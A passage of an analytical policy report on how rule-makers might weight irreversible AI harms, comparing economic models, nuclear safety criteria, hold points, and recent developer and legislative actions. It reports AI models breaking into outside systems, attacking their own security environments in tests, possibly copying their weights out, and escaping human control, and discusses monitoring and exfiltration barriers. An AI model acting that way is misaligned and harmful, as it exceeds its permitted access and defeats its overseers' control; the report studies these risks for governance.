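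The right volatility is also unclear. Analysts can measure the volatility of copper or oil from years of prices, but nobody has a price series for the ratio of an AI system's benefits to its expected permanent harm. A rule-maker therefore could not say whether 20% or 40% was closer to the truth, and the weight at 40% would be nearly double the weight at 20%.

Pindyck's main derivation assumes some traded asset, or a mixture of them, rises and falls with the project's value. He suggests this may not hold for a new product unlike any existing one. The same formula works without that assumption, but no theory then gives the correct discount rate unless one makes restrictive assumptions about what investors or managers want. Extinction fits the traded-asset assumption particularly badly, because no asset pays out afterwards.

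In *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, Pindyck considers projects whose cost the firm doesn't know in advance, such as the nuclear power plants of the 1980s. The firm is uncertain about prices it can't control, and about how much time, effort and material the job will take, which it can learn only by doing the work. He shows that these two kinds of uncertainty affect the decision to invest very differently. If people can learn about an AI danger only by using the system, as in Gans's model of learning by doing, this reason for a multiple above 1 disappears.

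Finally, the multiple shrinks towards 1 as the time available for waiting runs out. Pindyck mentions a patent about to expire and a market with room for only one firm. A developer racing a competitor could say it is in the same position, but a regulator that covers both companies can make them both wait, so the multiple suits regulators better than companies. The firm in the model also pays the whole cost itself, whereas the public would bear most of the harm from an AI catastrophe.

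A range of 2 to 4 is therefore only a rough guide, but its source, unlike the other two, is a model in which irreversibility is the reason for the extra strictness.

### Aversion to large accidents

The Dutch nuclear limits are stricter about large accidents than expected deaths alone would require. To set limits of this kind, engineers draw a curve showing how often a site causes accidents that kill at least n people, for every value of n, and require the curve to stay below a line:

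tolerated yearly frequency of n or more deaths = C ÷ n^α

On the logarithmic scales engineers use, C sets the height of the line and α its steepness. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter, describes a line with α = 1 as risk neutral, because an accident with ten times as many deaths has to be ten times rarer. The Dutch limits fall with the square of the death toll, so they have α = 2, which appears as a slope of −2. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency (2009) reported that European practice was converging on a line with α = 2, starting at 1 in 1,000 a year for accidents with one death. At ten deaths this gives 1 in 100,000, the same as the Dutch limit.

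A slope of −2 makes the limit n times stricter for an accident that kills n people than a risk-neutral line of the same height at one death would. An accident with 1,000 deaths therefore has, in effect, a weight of 1,000. This weight depends only on the death toll, so the premium ratio is still 1 and the slope does not provide a weight on permanence for AI. A permanent loss of human control in which nobody died would not appear on the graph.

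The Danish line also gives absurd results for extinction. For 8 billion deaths, it would allow a yearly probability of about 1 in 64 billion trillion. Even a risk-neutral line starting from the same point would allow only 1 in 8 trillion, and no developer could produce evidence for a probability that low. Engineers designed these lines for chemical plants and similar hazards, and extending them by seven or eight orders of magnitude gives a rule-maker very little guidance.

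TU Delft attributes the steeper slope to public aversion to large death tolls, but it is doubtful that the public feels this way. ICSI, a French institute for industrial safety, reviewed studies of how people compare one large accident with many small ones that kill the same number in total, and found more evidence against this aversion than for it.

Another problem with criterion lines, which Evans and Verlander (1997) raised in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, is that they give inconsistent judgments. Evans and Høj (2023) give a small example in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*. One system has an accident that kills 10 people once every 10 years, and another has an accident that kills 100 people once every 100 years. With a risk-neutral line of 1 ÷ n, each system uses exactly its whole limit. Together, with a doubled limit,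 they should also use all of it, but they use only 55%, because the test uses only the worst point on each curve, and the two systems have their worst points at different numbers of deaths.

Separate limits for recoverable and permanent harm have the same defect. Suppose one release uses the whole limit for recoverable harm and carries no permanent risk, and another uses the whole limit for permanent harm and carries no recoverable risk. Together they use only half of what two releases are allowed under each limit. A weighted sum avoids this, because if two releases each use the whole limit, their total is exactly twice the limit. Evans and Verlander recommended minimising expected disutility, which is the average harm after each outcome is scored for how bad it is, and a weighted sum is a simple rule of that kind. Their argument therefore supports using a weight but doesn't determine its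 size.

### What growth economists would tolerate

Economists have also estimated how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for the growth that AI might bring. Their estimates depend heavily on the curvature of utility, which is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With a curvature of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. With a curvature above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling that even infinite consumption cannot exceed.

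Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts from what Americans appear to pay for safety. A typical estimate puts a year of life at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000 a person, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. In his simplest model AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance of ending humanity for each year that it runs. It is worth running for another year as long as

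yearly chance of extinction × value of a year of life < growth rate

At first the left-hand side is 1% × 6 = 6%, so society should run the AI. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, and society should stop once it is worth ten. With a curvature of 1, that happens after 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the total chance of extinction reaches 33%. With a curvature of 2, it happens after four and a half years and the total risk is 4%. With a curvature of 3, the total risk is 2%. If the yearly danger were 2%, the left-hand side would start at 12% and society should not run the AI at all, whatever the curvature.

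Jones also calculates the highest one-off chance of extinction worth accepting when AI is adopted. He assumes that without AI, consumption would grow by 2% a year and 1% of people would die each year.

| What AI would bring | Curvature just above 1 | Curvature 2 | Curvature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

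Halving the death rate makes a big difference because the limit on the value of consumption doesn't apply to longer lives. Jones (2024) published a version of the paper in *American Economic Review: Insights*.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask a similar question and get a much wider range of answers. They compare growth of 1.75% a year without AI with much faster growth under an AI that has taken over economic decisions, and they assume that a misaligned AI would kill everyone immediately. The table uses 30% growth and a 3% discount rate. The last column follows from their result for a curvature of 1, which implies that consumption starts at about 47,000 times the subsistence level, but the column itself is not in their paper.

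| Curvature | Highest tolerated chance of extinction | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | 3 |
| 1 | 45% | 11 |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 |

The paper's running text gives the third figure as 0.0028%, but its table shows a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%.

At a curvature of 2, Jones tolerates thousands of times as much risk as Growiec and Prettner. Most of the gap comes from the value of a year of life, shown in the last column. Jones fixes it at six years of consumption whatever the curvature, while Growiec and Prettner let it follow from the curvature and the distance above subsistence. A person who valued a year of life at 47,000 years of consumption would give up almost any comfort to avoid a tiny risk of death, and people don't behave like that. The 0.001% figure is therefore hard to take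 seriously as a guide to what the public would accept. Growiec and Prettner's preferred range, a curvature above 1, still rules out the very large gambles that a curvature of 1 allows, and Jones agrees about that.

These tolerated risks also apply only if the choice is between taking the gamble and never taking it. Growiec and Prettner calculate that, even with a curvature of 1, society should give up about 87% of its consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction, at the same growth and discount rates. Someone who would accept a 45% risk if no safer version were available may still give up a lot of consumption to get one. Jones also notes that it may be best to delay using AI until people have made it safer.

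### Why curvature doesn't give a weight

Both papers compare extinction with extra consumption. A weight on permanent harm instead compares extinction with an equally large disaster from which society recovers, and in Jones's model that weight is 1. His planner treats a 10% chance of human extinction the same as the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces a 10% chance of dying in both cases. He says that many people instinctively see the two as different, and that acting on this instinct could lead to stricter limits.

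Curvature hardly matters for an ordinary release. It has a large effect in Jones's tables because the gains there are huge. For a small gain, applying his rule requires only the value of a year of life today, which he sets at six years of consumption whatever the curvature. A release with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing extinction would be worthwhile if it permanently raised consumption by more than 6 in 100,000, or about $2.40 per person per year. Many people would find that threshold shockingly low, and it is low because the model counts extinction as the sum of individual deaths.

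Curvature also affects how bad a recoverable disaster is. Under Jones's assumptions, a year in which nobody is alive is about nine times as bad as a year in which everyone's consumption halves if the curvature is 1, six times as bad if it is 2, and four times as bad if it is 3. The ratio falls because losing half of one's consumption does more harm when curvature is higher. Raising the curvature to be more careful about extinction would therefore make extinction look less bad relative to a severe depression.

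Growiec and Prettner offer one reason for a weight above 1. Individuals can accept some risk of death because others survive and have children, but a species has no such hedge against extinction. They cite work on evolution which found that the best strategies are more averse to a risk that everybody shares than to an equal risk that strikes individuals separately. They don't put a number on the weight, but suggest that any extra weight on extinction would work like a higher discount rate. Their results don't support this. At a curvature of 2, raising the discount rate from 3% to 5% slightly increases the risk of immediate extinction that society should accept, from about 0.0012% to 0.0013%.

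They also warn that their method uses one number for both how evenly people want to spread consumption over time and how willing humanity is to risk its existence. They call this uncharted territory. They consider low curvatures partly because political leaders and the heads of AI companies may be much less averse to existential risk than most people. A company that chose its own curvature could justify almost any risk.

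### Counting the lost future twice

If the permanent disaster is s times as large as the recoverable one, the weighted rule has to become

probability of recoverable harm + s × w × probability of permanent harm ≤ limit

In the invented case, the release fails if s × w is more than 6. Suppose assessors judge the permanent disaster to be five times as large (s = 5) because it also destroys the lives of later generations. With no added weight (w = 1), the total is 4 + 5 = 9 in 100,000 and the release passes. If a committee then applies a weight of 5 because extinction would destroy humanity's future, the total becomes 4 + 25 = 29 in 100,000. The release now fails because the committee has counted the loss of future generations twice.

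A rule-maker can avoid double counting by writing down what the weight is for. If it represents the lost future, assessors should leave the lost future out of their estimate of the harm's size. If it comes from the investment multiple, it represents quasi-option value, which a company may already have counted by comparing release with waiting. Neither the lost future nor quasi-option value includes the evolutionary argument about shared risks.

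### When size swamps the weight

Disagreement about the size of a permanent harm can matter more than any plausible weight. Lowering the discount rate from 4% to 1% quadrupled the present value of a permanent yearly loss, as large a change as the highest multiple in the table for investment. If assessors count many future generations and conclude that extinction is 10,000 times as bad as the recoverable disaster, the invented release's risk of permanent harm can be at most 6 in a billion. A weight of 2 would lower this limit to 3 in a billion. The release's risk is 1 in 100,000, more than 1,000 times either limit.

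Growiec and Prettner point out that without discounting, a future in which humans never die out has infinite value, so any finite future is worse. In Jones's model, if AI's only benefit is higher consumption, the tolerated risk falls to zero as the discount rate does. The weighted rule then becomes a prohibition whatever the weight, as the Norwegian formula did for permanent damage.

Unlimited benefits cause the opposite problem. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a curvature of 0.7 combined with fast growth usually justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that, if AI also halves the death rate, a very low discount rate raises the acceptable risk above 90% even at a curvature of 3. A longtermist who cares equally about all future people could therefore support either a ban or near-total permission, depending on whether they expect AI to lengthen lives. For the weight to matter,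 a rule-maker first has to cap both the harm and the benefits, for example by choosing a discount rate or a fixed period. That choice will probably affect the result more than the weight does.

### Buying room for permanent risk

A single limit lets a company offset a higher risk of one kind of harm with a lower risk of the other. At a weight of 5, the invented release scores 9 in 100,000. If the company removed the recoverable risk completely, perhaps by protecting power grids against its model, it could let the permanent risk rise from 1 to 2 in 100,000 and still pass, with a score of exactly 10 in 100,000. The total chance of a disaster would fall from 5 to 2 in 100,000, but the chance of a permanent one would double.

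Someone who was sure that 5 was the right weight might not mind much, because the new release would be only slightly worse than the old one and both would be within the limit. But the weight is a guess. If the right number were 10, the old release would score 14 and the new one 20, so the exchange would have made a bad situation considerably worse. The companies would also tend to trade in this direction, because they have more data about recoverable harms and can more easily show that they have reduced them. Misclassifying a permanent scenario as recoverable would have a similar effect, since it would divide that scenario's score by the weight.

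If the industry in the earlier example made the same exchange in all 20 of its yearly releases, the chance of a permanent disaster over 50 years would rise from about 1% to about 2%.

A company could keep the weighted sum and add a ceiling on permanent risk that applies however much other risks fall. With a weight of 5 and a ceiling of 1 in 100,000, the invented release would pass both tests, but the company could not use safer grids to justify an extinction risk above the ceiling. The company has to choose the ceiling with the weight in mind. At a ceiling of 1 in 1,000,000 and a weight of 5, permanent risk could never use more than 5% of the total allowance, so the ceiling would usually be what limits permanent risk and the weight would rarely change a decision.

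## When should an irreversible step be prohibited outright?

If a company lowers its ceiling on the risk of permanent disaster to zero, the ceiling becomes a prohibition. It would rule out the hypothetical release, which has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing such a disaster, and even a release with a 1 in a trillion chance.

A rule-maker can prohibit an outcome, such as human extinction, or a step that might lead to it, such as publishing a model's weights. No developer can guarantee that such an outcome will never happen, but anyone can see whether a developer has published a model's weights. A hold point is weaker than a ban because it lets the developer take the step after producing specified evidence or waiting a specified time.

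| Rule | Example | What reveals a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on an outcome | No AI system may permanently escape human control | The disaster, when it is too late |
| Ban on a step | Nobody may publish the files of a model above a stated level of ability | The publication |
| Hold point that depends on evidence | No larger training run until monitoring works | A run that starts without the evidence |
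| Hold point that depends on time | No use of a new model in AI research for 60 days | The date of first use |

AI companies have mostly adopted hold points. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) described the usual form, in which a developer promises to delay deployment or development if a model reaches a capability threshold before the safeguards are ready. A hold point works as a ban if nobody can produce evidence that the safeguards are ready, but it may not restrain the developer much if the developer decides what counts as evidence.

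### Does a ban with no minimum probability forbid everything?

A ban on any chance of a permanent disaster, taken literally, forbids even doing nothing, because holding a model back may also add a small chance of disaster, for example if a less careful competitor gains ground. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that carefully built AI systems are likely to be among the best defences against carelessly built ones, but concedes that developers can never reduce the risks to zero.

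A company could repair the rule by always choosing the option with the lowest probability of permanent disaster. But then a difference of 1 in a billion would outweigh any benefit, even a medicine that saved a million lives. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1 in a billion chance of extinction equals 8 expected deaths. Refusing the medicine would be right only if extinction were more than 125,000 times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive. Some people who count all future generations would accept that figure, but no assessor could reliably detect a difference of 1 in a billion between two options.

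The other way to repair the ban is to ignore probabilities below a stated minimum, which turns it into an ordinary limit. If the company ignores permanent risks below 1 in a billion and keeps its separate limit of 1 in 10,000 for recoverable harm, its premium ratio is 100,000. That is very strict, and the company would have to justify the ratio like any other.

OpenAI's pledge of 30 November 2026, that it would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control over the future, would be an unlimited premium if OpenAI meant that no benefit could justify any chance of losing control. With no probability attached, the words commit the company to much less. Give a successful superintelligence a value of 1, never building it a value of 0, and losing control a value of −K. The pledge requires only that K be greater than zero. A developer that maximises expected value would then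 build if

probability of losing control < 1 ÷ (1 + K)

The limit is 50% if K is 1 and 0.1% if K is 999. It reaches zero only if K is infinite.

OpenAI evidently does not intend an infinite K. In the same post, it says that continuing to build smarter AI is imperative. It proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and people could loosen these limits as safety techniques improve. It also wants developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. A developer can pass these hold points while some risk remains.

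### How nuclear engineers make "never" testable

Nuclear regulators have the same difficulty with accidents that would contaminate a large area. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants: Design* (2016) requires designers to have "practically eliminated" event sequences that could cause a large or early release of radioactive material. They must show that each sequence is physically impossible or, with a high level of confidence, extremely unlikely. The agency counts a release as large if protective measures limited in time and area would not be enough to protect people and the environment. This definition depends on how well a region could cope afterwards, which is closer to irreversibility than a death toll is.

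Designers address the accident sequences one at a time. Molten fuel could burst out of the reactor vessel under high pressure and damage the containment building, so new designs have valves that release the pressure first. Hydrogen could build up and explode, so designers install devices that recombine it with oxygen. WENRA, an association of Western European nuclear regulators, does not let a designer claim practical elimination just by calculating a probability below some cut-off. The designer also needs physical reasons to believe the calculation.

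Practical elimination still allows some risk. For new reactor designs, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal is no more than one large radioactive release per million years of a reactor's operation. Four hundred reactors that only just met this goal would together have a large release about once every 2,500 years on average. A permanent AI disaster would call for a stricter standard, since people have recovered, slowly and at great cost, from even the worst nuclear accidents.

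AI developers could use the method for some routes to permanent harm. Suppose a company worries that a model with 1,000 gigabytes of files will copy itself to outside computers. If the building's connections physically cannot send out more than 10 gigabytes a day, copying the files would take at least 100 days, which gives the company plenty of time to notice. Outsiders could check the connections. The company would still have to deal with other routes, such as an employee carrying the files out on a disk.

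Practical elimination is much less convincing when designers cannot list the routes to the outcome. A capable AI system might search for a route that engineers overlooked, which molten fuel cannot do. Nobody could honestly claim high confidence today that loss of human control in general has been ruled out. A rule requiring practical elimination would therefore prohibit some steps until researchers understood them better, without anyone having to decide on a permanent ban.

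### Publishing a model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Publishing the weights is therefore the clearest case of an irreversible step, although it may cause no harm, or only harm that can be recovered from.

In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi argues that a law cannot deal with catastrophic risk if it lets anyone publish any model, whatever the government concludes about its dangers. The post discusses the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Trahan and Obernolte that would give the government an emergency power to shut models down. Officials could use this power on a model that runs on its developer's servers, but they could not find and delete every private copy of published weights. Some supporters of open models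 objected to the bill because a regulator could later move its thresholds to cover those models. That is a reasonable worry for researchers and small companies that depend on open models, and a reason to tie any ban to a specific dangerous ability.

The two-period example from the discussion of waiting, with earnings of 10 a period and a 10% chance of danger, also applies to the choice between publishing a model's weights and offering access through the developer's own servers. Publishing now corresponds to deploying when the loss is permanent, worth 5. Keeping the weights corresponds to deploying with the option to withdraw, worth 17.5. Publication may also bring an extra benefit, x, in each period of use.

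- Publish now: 5 + 2x
- Keep the weights for one period, then publish if the model is safe: 17.5 + 0.9x

Publishing now is better only if x is more than about 11.4, which means publication must more than double the benefit of 10 from ordinary access. This assumes that a period of ordinary access reveals the danger, which it might not if the danger comes from changes that only people with the weights can make.

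A developer's safety argument can show when publishing a model's weights should be prohibited. When OpenAI released Astra, its argument relied on the model refusing harmful requests, on software that blocks misuse and on monitoring that can stop a task. Someone with a copy of the weights could train away the refusals and run the model without the other two safeguards. If the risk is acceptable only because of safeguards that a recipient can remove, the developer should not publish the weights. A regulator can check whether the argument depends on such safeguards without estimating the probability of a disaster. The case for a ban weakens once someone else has published the weights of an equally capable model, because publishing another adds little risk.

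### Letting AI build its successor

Recursive self-improvement means using AI models to build the next generation of AI models. The danger is that models could build their successors before people have understood the existing ones. According to Storyboard18's *Anthropic co-founder warns AI could design its own successor by 2030*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, thinks existing safeguards may no longer be enough once an AI system begins training its successor.

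This step is harder to observe than publication because companies take it gradually. Amodei describes a spectrum, from models that write code for filtering data to future models that would each build a successor without human involvement or understanding. He thinks the far end would be "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company. Anthropic is already partway along this spectrum. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reported that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. A ban on building AI "without people" would also be easy to evade, since a company could have one employee approve whatever the model proposed.

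OpenAI's framework calls for a halt at the Critical threshold for self-improvement. A model reaches this threshold if it is a research agent better than human scientists, or if it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 (for instance, four weeks) and keeps that up for several months. The speed test would come very late, because at four weeks a generation, a developer could build three new generations in three months before it was sure the model had met the test. The halt would do much more good if evaluators recognised the research agent first.

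Amodei proposes a waiting period during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. He suggests that Congress initially set it at 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency extend it substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period as an experiment and exempts safety work. An inspector could check two dates, the end of training and the first use in research, which is easier than judging how much people contributed.

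The table shows the effect if each new model does all the work on the next and nothing else happens during the wait.

| Time to build a generation | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.0 a year | 1.9 a year | 1.5 a year | 1.3 a year |
| 4 weeks | 13 a year | 8.7 a year | 4.1 a year | 3.1 a year |

A waiting period slows development substantially only when development is fast. Even if a model could build its successor instantly, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, and a 14-day wait would allow 26. The previous model and the company's staff would keep working during the wait, so the real delay would be shorter.

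Häggström (2026) calculated in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that if Anthropic is six generations away from being unable to stop its AI, waiting 14 days for each one would add 84 days. By the same arithmetic, Amodei's legal minimum would add 360 to 540 days. Häggström called the 14-day offer inadequate and said that Anthropic should abandon the project if it might kill everyone. He probably underrates the value of even a short wait in establishing a rule that a regulator could later extend, but 14 days is very little time to discover that a new model is deceiving its developers.

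The waiting period would also end whether or not anyone had learned anything. In the earlier economic models, delay was valuable because it brought information, so the agency's power to extend the wait matters more than its initial length. The hold point would be much stronger if the agency could demand specified evidence before the wait ended. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI said that nothing in the proposal would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically, Common Dreams (2026) reported. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that scientists cannot reliably tell how dangerous a particular model will be, so companies might carry on dangerously with a stamp of approval. Their objection applies to any hold point that depends on evidence, and it is a reason to keep the hold point closed when the evidence is poor, as regulators do when they apply practical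 elimination.

### Widening access before anyone can monitor it

A developer can usually revoke a model's access to the internet or to company systems, but it cannot always undo what the model did with that access. If nobody was monitoring the model, the developer may not know there is anything to undo. If the model had secretly copied its weights elsewhere, for example, granting the access would have become an irreversible step.

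Developers have already made this mistake, though the results were recoverable. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face also accessed four other public services. Anthropic's models reached the internet from test environments run by other companies and broke into the systems of three organisations. One of Meta's models hacked another company after a configuration error gave it internet access. A ban on giving untested models internet access might not have prevented these incidents, because nobody had decided to let the models attack anyone. The rule for this step has to cover physical and software barriers as well as people's decisions.

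OpenAI responded with a hold point. Since August, it has required its new monitoring for models at least as capable as its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol during all reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards) and all evaluations that involve tools. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false.

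An outright ban would be excessive here, since the developer can supply the missing safeguard and then go ahead. But the hold point depends on people being able to monitor the model at all. In its post of 30 November, OpenAI says that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, and proposes that the test for passing the first shared threshold should focus on how well people can monitor them. If monitoring keeps getting harder, this hold point could become a ban on more capable models, and OpenAI would have to decide whether it intended one.

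### What happened to the halt rule when Astra reached Critical

OpenAI's rule for the Critical level is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. GPT-6 Astra was the first model for which it had to apply this rule. The 2025 framework described controls for the High level but left the Critical ones for later.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities, and paused internal work on Astra that fell short of its new security controls |
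| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release; kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted that run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical, and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |

OpenAI paused only the Astra development activities that did not yet meet the stricter controls, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Some training and evaluation met them, and smaller-scale work continued.

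Whether OpenAI followed its rule depends on when the rule took effect. If it applied only from the formal rating on 1 September, OpenAI had already specified its safeguards and had nothing left to halt. If it applied from 7 August, OpenAI should have stopped everything until it had defined a Critical standard, and on 18 August it was still describing requirements it had defined over the previous weeks. OpenAI says in its compliance document that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, which favours the earlier date. But the halt rule requires OpenAI only to specify safeguards, and its 7 August announcement listed some. The wording is loose enough that OpenAI could defend either reading.

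The delay did produce evidence. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, researchers gave the models extremely hard hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but it is weak evidence about very rare behaviour. Even 300 tests without an attempt would rule out only rates above about 1%, and a model in wide use may do millions of tasks.

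OpenAI then released Astra in stages. It planned to give the most advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers and then to more people working on defence. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. Restricting access suits an irreversible danger much better than publishing the weights would, because OpenAI could still withdraw the model.

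OpenAI's framework therefore worked as a hold point that the company lifted on its own judgement, on the day it confirmed the danger. The rule probably slowed the company down, but so did the Hugging Face breach, which involved a different model, and the two effects are hard to separate. Later in September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

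### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Anthropic promised in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3, in February 2026, dropped that commitment. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards and promised to match competitors' safeguards if they were more effective and cost about the same. But it turned some of the most demanding measures, including a high standard of protection against model theft, into recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI's researchers were particularly concerned at first that Anthropic would be more likely to deploy models that posed unacceptable risks.

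The policy now has separate columns for what Anthropic plans to do and what it thinks the industry should do. Anthropic attributes the difference to the limits of what any single developer can achieve. That is candid, but the change removes the part of the policy that resembled a prohibition. Before February, Anthropic had said it would stop at a certain point even if others did not. Since then, the strictest measures have depended on everyone adopting them.

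Anthropic has nevertheless delayed work when no rule required it. It postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress. Amodei said the delay let staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in Anthropic's internal systems. The number does not measure how serious the problems were, but it shows that waiting can produce useful information.

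Outsiders cannot verify much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software practitioner's blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day that training starts. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work and so is exempt from the 14-day wait. Its share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors, so the blogger believes that Anthropic did postpone something. A company that controls its own hold point can take credit for it and still be free to ignore it, so the legal version of Amodei's proposal matters more than the voluntary one.

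### The Sanders and Casar bill

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a much more direct prohibition, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would ban anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had established safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face forced dissolution. The agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that somebody built, and the United States would seek international agreements to prevent it elsewhere.

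The bill's pause is a hold point that depends on a working regulator. Its permanent ban has no such condition, so it would apply even to a superintelligence that its developers could somehow prove safe. The bill contains no probability and in effect treats the chance of a permanent disaster as too high, or too uncertain, to weigh case by case. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who supports the bill in a personal capacity, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome on the current path, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). For anyone who shares that estimate, ordinary risk arithmetic supports a ban without an irreversibility premium.

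The bill's ban covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. It also covers systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The disempowerment test targets permanent harm, but an evaluator could hardly run it, and a developer might discover a model's abilities only after training it. The performance test is easier to run, but it could cover useful systems with little chance of causing a permanent disaster, since today's models already outperform people on many tasks. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, gives a narrower definition, with "exceeds" in place of "match or exceed" and "most domains" in place of "a broad range". A ban with criminal penalties needs one definition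 that developers can test in advance.

According to the press release, the bill would also immediately halt AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans. This is the closest the bill comes to banning a step, although Congress would still have to decide where ordinary programming help ends.

The Sanders-Casar bill to ban AI superintelligence has little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump opposes restraint. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported that he told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence."

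Much of the AI industry has attacked even Amodei's milder proposal. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei devotes pages to controlling AI and none to controlling the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. He also expects incumbents to write rules that only large companies can afford to follow, keeping everybody else out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei had answered a similar charge in August, when he told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow the leading companies and exempt smaller ones. Exempting small companies makes sense for paperwork but much less for an irreversible step, since weights from a small company are just as hard to recall.

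Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, made nearly the opposite criticism. He agreed with many of Amodei's proposals but said the only federal bill Anthropic had supported would not have enacted them, and he predicted that the company would keep opposing strong safety laws. Anthropic can settle that argument by supporting a bill that includes the waiting period.

### When competitors take the step anyway

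More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The letter, which thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

Suppose a careful developer adds 1 in 100,000 a year to the chance of a permanent disaster and four less careful ones add 3 in 100,000 each, for a total of 13 in 100,000. If a unilateral ban stops the careful developer and the others carry on as before, the total falls to 12. If the careful developer's customers and staff move to the others and raise their combined risk by more than a twelfth, the total rises above 13 and the ban has increased the risk. If the careful developer's example persuades one of the others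 to stop as well, the total falls to 9. The case for a unilateral ban therefore depends heavily on how competitors respond, which nobody can estimate well.

People who want the leading companies to stop even if others continue call the strategy SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander opposes it. He supports a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen, in which case the world will need safety-minded companies at the frontier. His critic thezvi replies in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that people helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason to continue. Häggström agrees, and holds that anybody on track to destroy the world must take any chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. This is a moral rule about one's own actions, so the arithmetic above does not refute it, but the rule also does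 not establish which government policy would make extinction least likely.

Amodei gives several reasons for calling a pause "infeasible and undesirable", including the danger that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included every relevant party. His answer would show whether competition is the real obstacle, or whether he thinks the benefits of AI and the losses from delay justify the remaining risk even when nobody else is racing.

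Competition weakens some of these bans more than others. If a rival publishes an equally capable model, refusing to publish one's own protects people very little. If a rival lets its AI build successors without supervision and loses control, a company that refused to do the same suffers the consequences along with everyone else. Both bans need a law that covers all developers and, eventually, agreements between countries. But a company that refuses to give its own models unmonitored access removes the risk that those models will escape, even if every competitor is careless, so it has no good reason to wait for others before adopting that rule.

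## Can developers estimate whether a harm would be recoverable?

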